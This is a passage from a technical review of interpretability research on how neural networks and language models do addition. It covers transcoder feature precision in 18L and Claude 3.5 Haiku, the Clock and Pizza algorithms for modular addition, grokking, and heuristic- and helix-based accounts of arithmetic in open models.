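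The "calc:" prefix mainly helps 18L, so the 1.4-point gap understates how far apart the two models would be on bare sums. But the prefix could also make the difference in precision look larger than it is. If it only partly establishes the context of arithmetic for 18L, that model's addition features would receive weaker input, and a feature close to its threshold would be active on only some of the problems it normally responds to. The feature's operand plot would then look patchy even if the model had a good detector for the property. Putting several solved sums before each problem and redrawing the plots would test this. If 18L's stripes became cleaner, part of the blur would come from the prompt.

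### What the transcoders could add

Anthropic trained a separate cross-layer transcoder for each model, under different conditions. The largest ones compare as follows:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining only | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
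| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The number of features can change how narrow they look, by simple counting. Take all the addition features that are active on at least one of the 10,000 problems and call their number $F$. If $k$ of them are active on the average problem, the total number of lit cells across all the operand plots is $10{,}000 \times k$, so the average feature lights up

$$\bar{C} = \frac{10{,}000 \times k}{F}$$

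cells. With 1,000 features, of which 40 are active at a time, the average is 400 cells. With 3,000 features and still 40 active, it is 133. The model underneath could be identical in both cases. So a larger transcoder would make Haiku look sharper if the number of active features stayed the same.

Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as 18L's, but it also activates about 2.7 times as many on each token. These differences nearly cancel out. On ordinary text, an average feature is active on about 8.8 tokens per million for 18L and 7.8 for Haiku. That is mildly reassuring, but these averages cover all kinds of text, so they may not hold for addition. A larger share of the features in Haiku's transcoder might be for arithmetic, and that alone would make its addition features narrower.

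Haiku's transcoder was also trained on more tokens per feature (about 530, compared with about 300 for 18L's), so more of 18L's features may be undertrained. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders had more interpretable features, according to two automatic scores. But they also trained the larger ones for longer, so the improvement could come from either size or training length.

The reconstruction errors seem to count against poor fit as the cause of blurry features. If it were the cause, Haiku's features should be the blurrier ones, since its transcoder misses about twice as much of what the MLPs do. But some of Haiku's MLP activity might be broad and messy, and a transcoder that captured only the tidy part would leave the mess in the error terms, which don't appear on any feature's operand plot. The better fit for 18L might mean that its transcoder captures more of that model's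 mess. Both error figures are also averages over general text, and the fit on two-digit sums could be quite different. Measuring the fit on the 10,000 addition prompts would help.

The evidence is better on how a transcoder can affect addition features when the model stays fixed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined three transcoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They started from 28 neurons in that layer that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) had identified as central to addition. These are only 0.2% of the layer's neurons, yet the model still adds well when researchers switch off all the layer's other neurons.

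Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for transcoder features that write to the same small part of the residual stream as these neurons. They found 48 in a transcoder with about 33,000 features and 87 in one of the same family with about 131,000. Their own transcoder had about 262,000 features, but only 50 of them wrote there. The number of features a transcoder splits the same computation into evidently depends on the training method as well as on the transcoder's size.

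Of the 87 features, 63 closely match individual neurons, and their operand plots resemble the neurons' plots, with an average correlation of 0.78. Only ten of the remaining 24 are active on addition problems, and those ten have vaguely periodic plots that match no single neuron. Removing all 24, or even reversing them, had no noticeable effect on the model's accuracy, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training.

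The other 24 features may still matter. Removing the 63 well-matched features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. Unless the two figures come from interventions of different strengths, the 24 do affect accuracy once the others are gone. Whatever their role, someone who saw their operand plots in a figure would probably conclude that Llama's addition is less precise than the other 63 features suggest, and the same could have happened with 18L.

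A transcoder can also make a model look more precise than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, another open model, a feature matching a neuron is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron. A narrow stripe on a feature's operand plot may therefore correspond to a wider one in the model.

Across four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of transcoder features in the later layers that match single neurons rises with model size from 3.6% to 17.7%. Shabalin and Piotrowski's explanation is that the larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same width. The increase therefore comes from the tool and is not evidence that larger models have cleaner neurons.

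These experiments mostly used transcoders that work on one layer at a time, so the results may not apply directly to Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders. In a preliminary look at two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They take this as a hint that the cross-layer connections do not reflect how the original model works. If they are right, artefacts could be a larger problem when comparing 18L with Haiku than in their own study.

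Anthropic could test much of this with transcoders it already has. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of a range of sizes for each model, from 300,000 features up to 10 million for 18L and 30 million for Haiku. They could plot the precision of the addition features against transcoder size for both models. If 18L's features were still getting sharper at 10 million, some of the blur would come from the transcoder. If they had levelled off while Haiku's were sharper at every size, it would be much more plausible that the blur comes from 18L itself.

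### Putting a number on precision

All of these checks need a score for precision. The simplest one extends the counting of cells to features that are more active on some problems than on others. Let $I$ be the set of cells on which the feature should be active according to its label, and $f(a,b)$ its activity on the problem $a+b$. The score is the share of the feature's activity that falls inside the pattern:

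$$S = \frac{\sum_{(a,b)\in I} f(a,b)}{\sum_{\text{all }(a,b)} f(a,b)}$$

Suppose a feature labeled "the sum is 95" is fully active on sums of 95 and half as active on sums of 94 and 96. There are 95 problems that sum to 94, 96 that sum to 95 and 97 that sum to 96, so the feature's score is $96/(96+47.5+48.5)$, or one half.

The same feature would get a perfect 1 with the looser label "the sum is 94 to 96". So the labels would have to come from a fixed list, applied by the same rule to both models, with each label's width reported next to the score. A feature that is active on a single cell of the stripe would also score 1, so one also has to measure how much of the ideal pattern the feature covers. It would also make sense to weight each feature by its effect on the answer, because otherwise thousands of features that hardly matter could dominate the average.

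For the purpose of explaining the accuracy gap, it may be more useful to measure the precision of the whole size estimate than that of single features. A researcher could train a simple predictor to read the sum from all the size features together, using half of the problems, and measure its typical error on the other half. This would give a rough value of $s$ for each model. Suppose it came out near 2 for 18L and near 1 for Haiku, and most of 18L's wrong answers were off by exactly ten. Imprecision would then be a convincing explanation of the 1.4 points. If $s$ were about 1 for both models, the cause would have to be something else. (An intervention on the model would still have to confirm the result.)

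As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a score for the addition features of 18L and Haiku, or of any other small and large model compared on equal terms. Researchers have used related measures for other purposes, some of which don't use transcoders. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of LLaMA 3 8B, ranks neurons by their Fisher score for each digit of the result. A Fisher score compares how much a neuron's average activity differs between groups of problems, such as those whose answers end in different digits, with how much its activity varies within each group. A neuron that is equally active on all sums ending in 5 and silent on the rest would score very high, and irregular activity within the groups would lower its score. Arora and colleagues ranked Llama's neurons by the probability that a neuron separates one class of sums from the others, and that measure would work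 equally well.

A fair comparison of two models would look at all the neurons that affect the answer, or at equally large random samples of them. Comparing only each model's best neurons would favor the larger model, which has more neurons to pick from. The highest score out of 500,000 will tend to beat the highest out of 50,000, even if neurons in the two models are equally precise on average.

Another approach is to measure how accurately a model represents numbers, regardless of which features or neurons do it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) applies probes to every layer of six models from three families. Probes are small readouts trained to recover a number from the model's internal activity. The best probe's accuracy is a lower bound on how accurately the layer represents the number, since a better probe might recover more. Probes need no hand-chosen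 labels, but the model may not use everything a probe can find.

The link from blur to wrong answers is only a suggestion for 18L, but it has some experimental support elsewhere. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) studies embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's input tokens before the first layer. In most of the open models it tests, the embeddings of numbers follow a regular pattern of waves, though some numbers fit it less precisely than others. These imprecise embeddings account for some of the models' arithmetic errors. Moving them closer to the pattern improved accuracy, so the imprecision at least partly caused the errors. This evidence concerns the input numbers rather than the features that combine them, and it compares numbers within a model rather than small models with large ones. The one model that departs from the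 pattern, OLMo 2 32B, has 32 billion parameters, so even a fairly large model can lack it.

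## How do small networks learn modular addition, and does widening them change the solution?

The comparison of 18L with Haiku mixes the effects of size, training and two different transcoders. Networks trained only on modular addition are much easier to compare. Researchers can train hundreds of them, change one setting at a time and check the result against an algorithm they can write down in full. But these networks are tiny and learn only one addition table, so the effects of size may not carry over to language models.

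Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number p, so if p is 113, 100+20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task, and most later work starts from their analysis. The network reads three tokens, a, b and "=", and predicts the answer at the last one. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and its single layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

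The network receives the 113 numbers as arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4 or that the numbers wrap round, so the network has to learn both facts from the sums.

### Adding numbers as angles

The network's solution is now known as the Clock algorithm. It places the numbers at equal distances round a circle, with the number a at the angle $w_k a$, where

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

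The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p−1 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 2 they go round twice, so each step covers double the angle.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two numbers it needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. With x for the angle of a and y for the angle of b, it can get them from the standard identities:

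$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\,\cos y + \cos x\,\sin y$$

Each term multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do part of this multiplication, because a head multiplies the content it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input numbers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four heads compute such products. The other two mainly amplify the inputs, and the MLP completes the calculation.

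The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\cos w_k(a+b)\,\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\,\sin w_k c = \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

This is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. Wrapping round needs no extra step, since a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores:

$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

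Take p = 7 and the sum 3+6, whose answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Together they make 462.9°, or 102.9° after removing a full turn, and that is the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 each score cos 51.4°, or 0.62. The right answer therefore leads by only 0.38, and a fairly small error in the angles could change the prediction. Adding the other frequencies widens the gap:

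| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Highest wrong score | Gap | Gap if the weights add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | 3.50 | 1.17 |

With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same score of −0.5. The last column divides each gap by the number of frequencies, to check whether the improvement comes only from adding more terms. The gap still triples, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at another. Every row uses the same method, so a network could become sharper by using more frequencies, and someone who looked only at its outputs might think it had found a better algorithm.

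For p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its closest competitor. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a full turn from the right one, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its closest competitor about 2.6. With the total weight fixed at 1, the gap would be 0.48, about 300 times the gap for one frequency. Using all 56 available frequencies would only roughly double the gap, to 1.01.

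Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, reproduce the matrix that turns neuron activity into scores with an error below 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula based on a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores makes the network clearly worse, while removing everything except these five frequencies reduces its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by 70%.

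Like the cell count for operand plots, these percentages can serve as a measure of precision.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, so the method isn't limited to transformers. Interventions on the weights show that the network's accuracy depends on the method's Fourier frequencies.

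### From memorising to calculating

During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network memorises the training pairs instead of using the Clock algorithm, and it gets nearly all of the other pairs wrong. Its accuracy on these unseen pairs stays low for thousands of epochs, then jumps to almost 100% at around epoch 10,000. This late, sudden generalisation is called grokking.

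Inside the network, the change is much more gradual. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at many points in training and measured how much worse the network did on the pairs it had memorised. The damage grew steadily between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, so the network was already relying on the Clock algorithm for those pairs. But the memorised answers still interfered with its predictions for new pairs. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed the memorised answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

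Weight decay does the clearing. It is a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, treat grokking as a contest between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Every new training pair makes the memorising circuit larger, while the generalising circuit already handles it.

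Suppose, using invented numbers, that memorising uses one unit of resources per training pair, while the Clock algorithm uses 1,000 units however many pairs there are. With 500 pairs, memorising uses fewer resources, so the network keeps memorising. With 3,000, the Clock algorithm uses a third as much as memorising, so training gradually shifts weight to it. Generalisation is delayed because the network learns the Clock algorithm more slowly than it memorises. The critical dataset size is the number of pairs at which the two are equally efficient, here 1,000.

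Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this and confirmed both. The first was that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on far fewer pairs. The second was that a network trained on close to the critical number of pairs may end up with a mixture of both circuits. One such network levelled off at 83% accuracy on unseen pairs.

Nanda and colleagues' runs broadly fit this picture. With 10% or 20% of the pairs for p = 113, their networks hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% they grokked, and with 60% or more they generalised immediately. One of the results is awkward, though. According to Varma and colleagues' theory, the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Yet for p = 53, networks trained with a weight decay of 1 never generalised, and networks trained with 5 did. (They might have got there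 with longer training, since weaker weight decay can slow grokking.)

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that the critical dataset size for grokking is larger for smaller models. Larger networks have more room to memorise, but memorising becomes less efficient relative to generalising as models grow. A network of width 32, for example, only partly generalised from 3,000 training examples. Huang and colleagues call their study preliminary, and this single example is not enough to establish how much extra width replaces how much data.

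This is the first effect of size on generality in this account, but it appears only near the critical dataset size, where a wider network may calculate while a narrower one memorises. With plenty of data, both calculate.

Longer training can also make a network of fixed size sharper. During the clearing-out phase, its weights concentrate on a few frequencies, and the sparsity score that Nanda and colleagues use rises steeply. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, see the same trend in modular addition with their own measure of how few frequencies dominate. So if two networks differ in both size and training length, as 18L and Haiku may, size isn't necessarily the reason one is sharper.

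### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the network can lead to a solution other than the Clock algorithm, which all such networks had seemed to learn. They worked with p = 59 and began with a one-layer transformer whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally, so it couldn't use attention to multiply.

It also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is easy to compute, because it is just an average:

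$$\frac{1}{2}\left(E_a + E_b\right) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The network only has to identify the slice containing the midpoint.

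It still has to double the angle, since the midpoint lies at half of $w_k(a+b)$, or directly opposite. Absolute values do this quite well, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. They also cancel the difference between a direction and its opposite. The neurons in these networks output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so two of them are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for an answer c is then approximately

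$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The second factor is the Clock score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. If they are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so that frequency provides no information about the answer.

In the example with p = 7 and a single frequency, the Pizza algorithm's scores for the right answer and its neighbour differ by the full 0.38 when the two input numbers are equal, but by only 0.08 when the inputs differ by 3. Other frequencies help because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually closer together on another. With all three frequencies, the gap is 3.5 for equal inputs and about 1.5 for every other pair, whereas the Clock algorithm has a gap of 3.5 for all pairs. The Pizza algorithm is just as general, but its scores are less precise because they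 vary with the difference between the inputs when they should depend only on the sum.

Zhong and colleagues reduced the trained network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. The network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three (the six leading dimensions of its embedding). An ordinary transformer that used the Clock algorithm reached 100% with six dimensions. Repeating the calculation at several frequencies therefore corrects errors in practice too, and the Pizza algorithm relies on this correction more than the Clock algorithm does.

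### Widening the network

Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate to find out when each algorithm appears. At 0 the attention is constant, at 1 it is normal, and values in between mix the two. They trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates and widths from 32 to 512. The number of neurons grew in proportion to the width, so the largest networks had roughly 200 times as many weights as the smallest.

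Most networks used the Clock algorithm above a certain attention rate and the Pizza algorithm below it, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. This boundary rose with width, so a narrow network might use the Clock algorithm at an attention rate where a wider one uses the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues show the boundary as a nearly straight line on a graph but don't state its slope, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. To follow the trend further, they trained networks of width 1,024 with normal attention, and after several tries they found one that used the Pizza algorithm.

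Their explanation is that a wider network has more powerful linear layers, while the attention from one position to another remains a single number. That seems plausible, but they used four attention heads at every width, and the boundary might move differently if the number of heads also grew with width.

Widening favours the algorithm whose scores are less even, which is the opposite of what a reader who expects larger networks to be crisper would predict. It doesn't reduce accuracy, because every network on the graph, which leaves out the minority of runs that failed, answered all the unseen pairs correctly. It doesn't change generality either. Over a 200-fold range in the number of weights, networks with circular embeddings that passed this test mostly used one of two closely related methods.

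Design choices other than width also affect which solution a network learns. Zhong and colleagues got what they call radically different results from two simple networks without attention, both 256 wide. One added the vectors for a and b before the neurons, and the other placed them side by side. The second was less likely to have circular embeddings, and its scores depended much less on the difference between a and b.

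### How many frequencies does a network use?

A wider network could instead become sharper by adding frequencies, as in the p = 7 table, and in theory this could help. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, cite a proof that the Fourier solution, which is built from these frequencies, maximises the margin. For weights of a given overall size, the margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and its closest competitor. McCracken and colleagues also note that one-layer MLPs use about p/2 frequencies, which would be 56 for p = 113, and that one-layer transformers use far fewer.

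The width of the residual stream can't explain this difference. Each frequency needs two dimensions, so all 56 would take up 112 of the 128 dimensions in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which uses only ten dimensions. The number of neurons may be a tighter limit. That network uses 44 neurons for frequency 14, and at this rate 512 neurons would be enough for about 11 frequencies. Widening the MLP could therefore make room for more frequencies, or provide more neurons for each one and smooth out their errors. Either would sharpen the scores without changing the method, though this inference is based on capacity rather than measurement.

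A rough calculation suggests why transformers stop at a handful. At any one frequency, about a third of the wrong answers score above one half. For p = 113 there are 56 distances from the right answer to consider, because being too high by some amount scores the same as being too low by it. If each frequency independently leaves a third of these in contention, four frequencies leave less than one. For p = 53, three are enough. Nanda and colleagues' runs come close to this:

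| Network | Runs | Frequencies used (average) | Variation in the scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, p = 53 | 5 | 3–4 (3.2) | 94% |
| One layer, p = 109 | 5 | 4–5 (4.2) | 97% |
| One layer, p = 113 | 5 | 3–5 (4.0) | 95% (one run) |
| Two layers, p = 113 | 5 | 3–5 (3.8) | 88% |
| One layer, dropout 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 (6.0) | 88% |
| One layer, dropout 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 (8.3) | 73% |

The last column shows how well a weighted sum of cosines at the network's frequencies fits its scores. In the two bottom rows, dropout replaced weight decay. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, so the network has to keep spare copies of what it computes. Dropout doubled the number of frequencies in some runs, while adding a second layer left the number unchanged. In these runs, the difficulty of the task and the type of regularisation affect the number of frequencies more than depth does.

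The dropout runs also show that more frequencies don't necessarily mean more precision. Networks trained with dropout at 0.2 used the most frequencies, but they fitted the Clock formula worst and were slightly less accurate than the others. More frequencies widen the gap only if the network computes each of them properly.

### Adding layers

These networks followed the cosine formula less closely with two layers than with one. The formula explained 95% to 97% of the variation in the scores with one layer (p = 109 and 113) and 88% with two. The difference was larger at the neurons, where certain combinations of activity should follow a single cosine or sine. Their fit to that curve averaged 97% with one layer (p = 109) and 84% with two.

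Training difficulties may explain some of the two-layer networks' lower precision. Nanda and colleagues saw sudden jumps in loss while training them, and three of the five finished with a test loss above 0.01, compared with around 0.0000002 for the one-layer networks. In the two-layer run with the lowest loss, the formulas explained 92% of the scores and 95% of the neuron activity, so a well-trained deeper network may be only a little less precise.

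Zhong and colleagues found that depth had a bigger effect. About 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings made of nearly perfect circles, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. In the rest, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind those shapes for later study. Their test for circles requires each of the four main directions in the embedding to match a single wave almost exactly. The standard method for finding those directions can blend waves of similar strength, so some networks that failed this strict test may still use clean circles. Even so, neither study found any sign that extra layers make the algorithm for modular addition crisper.

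A deeper network can use its extra layer to look up variables before adding. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition with p = 59, where either number could be replaced by a variable defined earlier in the text. Given "b=17" and then "b+19", it has to look up b before it adds. The first attention layer links each variable to its value, the second fetches the values, and a single MLP does all the addition, whether the inputs were numbers or variables. When the researchers isolated this part of the network and ran it on every pair of numbers, it was right on 99.94% of them. The full network was right on 99.4% of pairs it had never seen added in any form.

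The second layer made the network more general by letting it reuse the same addition on a new kind of input. The addition itself did not have to become more precise. Haiku reuses its lookup-table features in a similar way, but such reuse doesn't require a large model, since a two-layer network can do it too.

### Corrections to the tidy picture

The Clock and the Pizza may differ less than they first appeared to. McCracken and colleagues treat the known solutions as versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by suitable numbers can identify it exactly. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

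Since 113 is prime, it can't be split exactly this way, but a frequency provides something similar. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart land at almost the same point on the circle, so the position roughly gives the remainder after division by 8. Combining several rough remainders identifies one answer. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of computing the same rough remainders.

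Newer work also supports this. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that found geometrically equivalent representations in models with different kinds of attention. If that finding holds up, Zhong and colleagues' boundary separates two implementations of one method, and widening a network changes the method even less than the implementations' separate names suggest.

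Fuentes and colleagues re-examined the network that Nanda and colleagues released. In an ideal Clock, a small change to the angle or length of one input rotates and scales the result without distorting it, so moving the input around a tiny circle makes the output trace a circle too. In the real network, the output traces an ellipse, typically about twice as long as it is wide. The output also moves around the ellipse in the reverse direction at about 1% of the points they sampled for frequency 14, and at 21% for frequency 42.

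The network nevertheless gets all 12,769 sums right. At an earlier stage of training, Fuentes and colleagues also compared the distortion for each unseen pair with the gap between the right answer and its closest competitor, and found almost no relationship. The network only ever receives 113 different numbers, so its computation can be crisp on those and fairly crude between them without affecting its answers.

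A network can also look imprecise because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Furuta and colleagues reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all the frequencies, which suggested a messier method than for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer of the same size as Nanda and colleagues' on multiplication with p = 113 and found the same pattern. Nguyen then rearranged the numbers, using the fact that every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, and that multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents.

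When the numbers were ordered by their exponents, only four frequencies stood out. The share of neurons that followed a single frequency rose from none to 97%, though the network was unchanged. For other tasks, even the right order may not be enough to reveal a clear pattern. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied multiplication modulo 165, which isn't prime. The numbers then fall into eight groups, and the transformer appears to use separate frequencies within them. A larger model that organises its numbers in a less familiar way could therefore look less crisp than a small one until someone finds the right description.

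## Do open models add with one algorithm or with many heuristics?

Two studies examined addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but they reached different conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", thousands of neurons that each follow a simple rule and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the models place numbers on a helix and combine them with the Clock algorithm. Extra size could sharpen some heuristics and leave others unchanged, but if the models use one algorithm, a cleaner helix would help with every sum.

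### Thousands of simple rules

In Llama3-8B, six attention heads and the MLPs together preserve 97% of the correct answer's score on addition. For all four arithmetic operations, one of these heads copies the first number to the last position, another copies the second number, and a third copies the operator. A probe can read the answer at that position from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so Nikankin and colleagues searched the later layers' MLPs for the neurons that produce it.

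They patched these neurons one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons. The model still adds correctly when the other neurons in those layers are fixed at their average activity. That leaves 3,200 neurons for addition. The numbers from 0 to 300 form 90,601 pairs, so the model can't be using a table with one neuron per pair.

The researchers then drew operand plots for the neurons and sorted the patterns into a few types of rule:

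| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 240 and 270 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Both numbers leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
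| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated values | The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Neurons that respond to the result usually promote the matching answers directly. Those that respond to only one of the numbers often pass that information on to later layers instead.

Several broad rules can together produce an exact answer, even when none of them identifies it alone. Suppose that 36+59 activates three neurons, each of which gives one point to every answer that fits its rule. The rules are "ends in 5", "between 70 and 100" and "between 90 and 120". Then 95 gets three points, while its closest competitors, such as 85, 105 and 96, get two.

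To label the neurons automatically, Nikankin and colleagues compared each one with a long list of possible rules. For a rule that covers 1,000 problems, for example, they took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and checked how many fit the rule. If at least 60% did, they gave the neuron that label. For rules about the result, they also considered how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer. By this test, 91% of the top neurons in Llama3-8B follow at least one rule.

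That figure is weaker evidence of precision than it seems, because the test only uses how the problems rank by the neuron's activation. A neuron that is fully active on sums ending in 5, and 81% as active on sums ending in 4 or 6, could get a perfect score for "ends in 5". The label is also just the best fit from a fixed list. One subtraction neuron is labeled "the result is a multiple of 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most, including 96, 192 and 384, are all multiples of 16.

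### Removing the rules

Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. In a more demanding test, Nikankin and colleagues identified the heuristics that apply to a single problem and removed the neurons that best fit them. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less.

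This shows that the operands and the labels are enough to predict which neurons matter for a problem. It is weaker evidence that the neurons work independently. A neuron that is highly active on a problem will probably matter there however the model adds, even if all the neurons read from a common representation of the sum.

In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons are inactive on problems they should respond to, and some only weakly promote the right answer. The model's errors therefore seem to come from unreliable or weak components, which is loosely similar to the suggestion that 18L's errors come from blurry ones.

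Pythia's developers released copies of the model from different points in training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the bag of heuristics replaces some earlier method. They found that it builds up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. In each copy, the neurons that would survive into the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing the heuristic neurons already destroyed accuracy at step 23,000. Small networks that grok modular addition, by contrast, memorise first and switch to calculation later. However, step 23,000 was the earliest copy with good arithmetic, so the study doesn't cover any less successful method that came before.

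The main results also hold for the other models in the study, which differ a lot in how well they add:

| Model | Answer readable from | Correct additions, numbers up to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | layer 17 of 28 | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | layer 14 of 32 | 30% |
| Llama3-8B | layer 16 of 32 | 97% |
| Llama3-70B | layer 39 of 80 | 97% |

Llama3-70B behaves most like Llama3-8B, and removing its heuristic neurons has a stronger effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign of a more sophisticated bag of heuristics, possibly due to the model's size and modern training. But size can't explain much of the difference between models in the table, because Llama3-8B is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B yet adds far more accurately, and Llama3-70B does no better than Llama3-8B. The study doesn't compare how precise the neurons are in the two Llama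 models.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how GPT-J represents single numbers rather than with its neurons. They gave the model every whole number from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different lengths, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Along the direction in which the representations of 0 to 99 differ most, position rises almost linearly with the number.

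They combined the two findings in one formula. For a number $a$, the activity is approximately

$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which they fitted to the data, places these nine values in the residual stream. A line and one circle would make an ordinary helix, like a corkscrew. Here one line is shared by four circles.

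Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 because the wave with that period is strong and because people write numbers in base ten. The wave of period 2 appears when they analyse 360 numbers but not 361, and they kept it because it made a difference in later experiments.

On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 has gone round three times and is at 216 degrees, the position of the digit 6. The number 59 is at 324 degrees, the position of 9. Together they make 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, and that is the position of 5. The other parts of the helix work in the same way:

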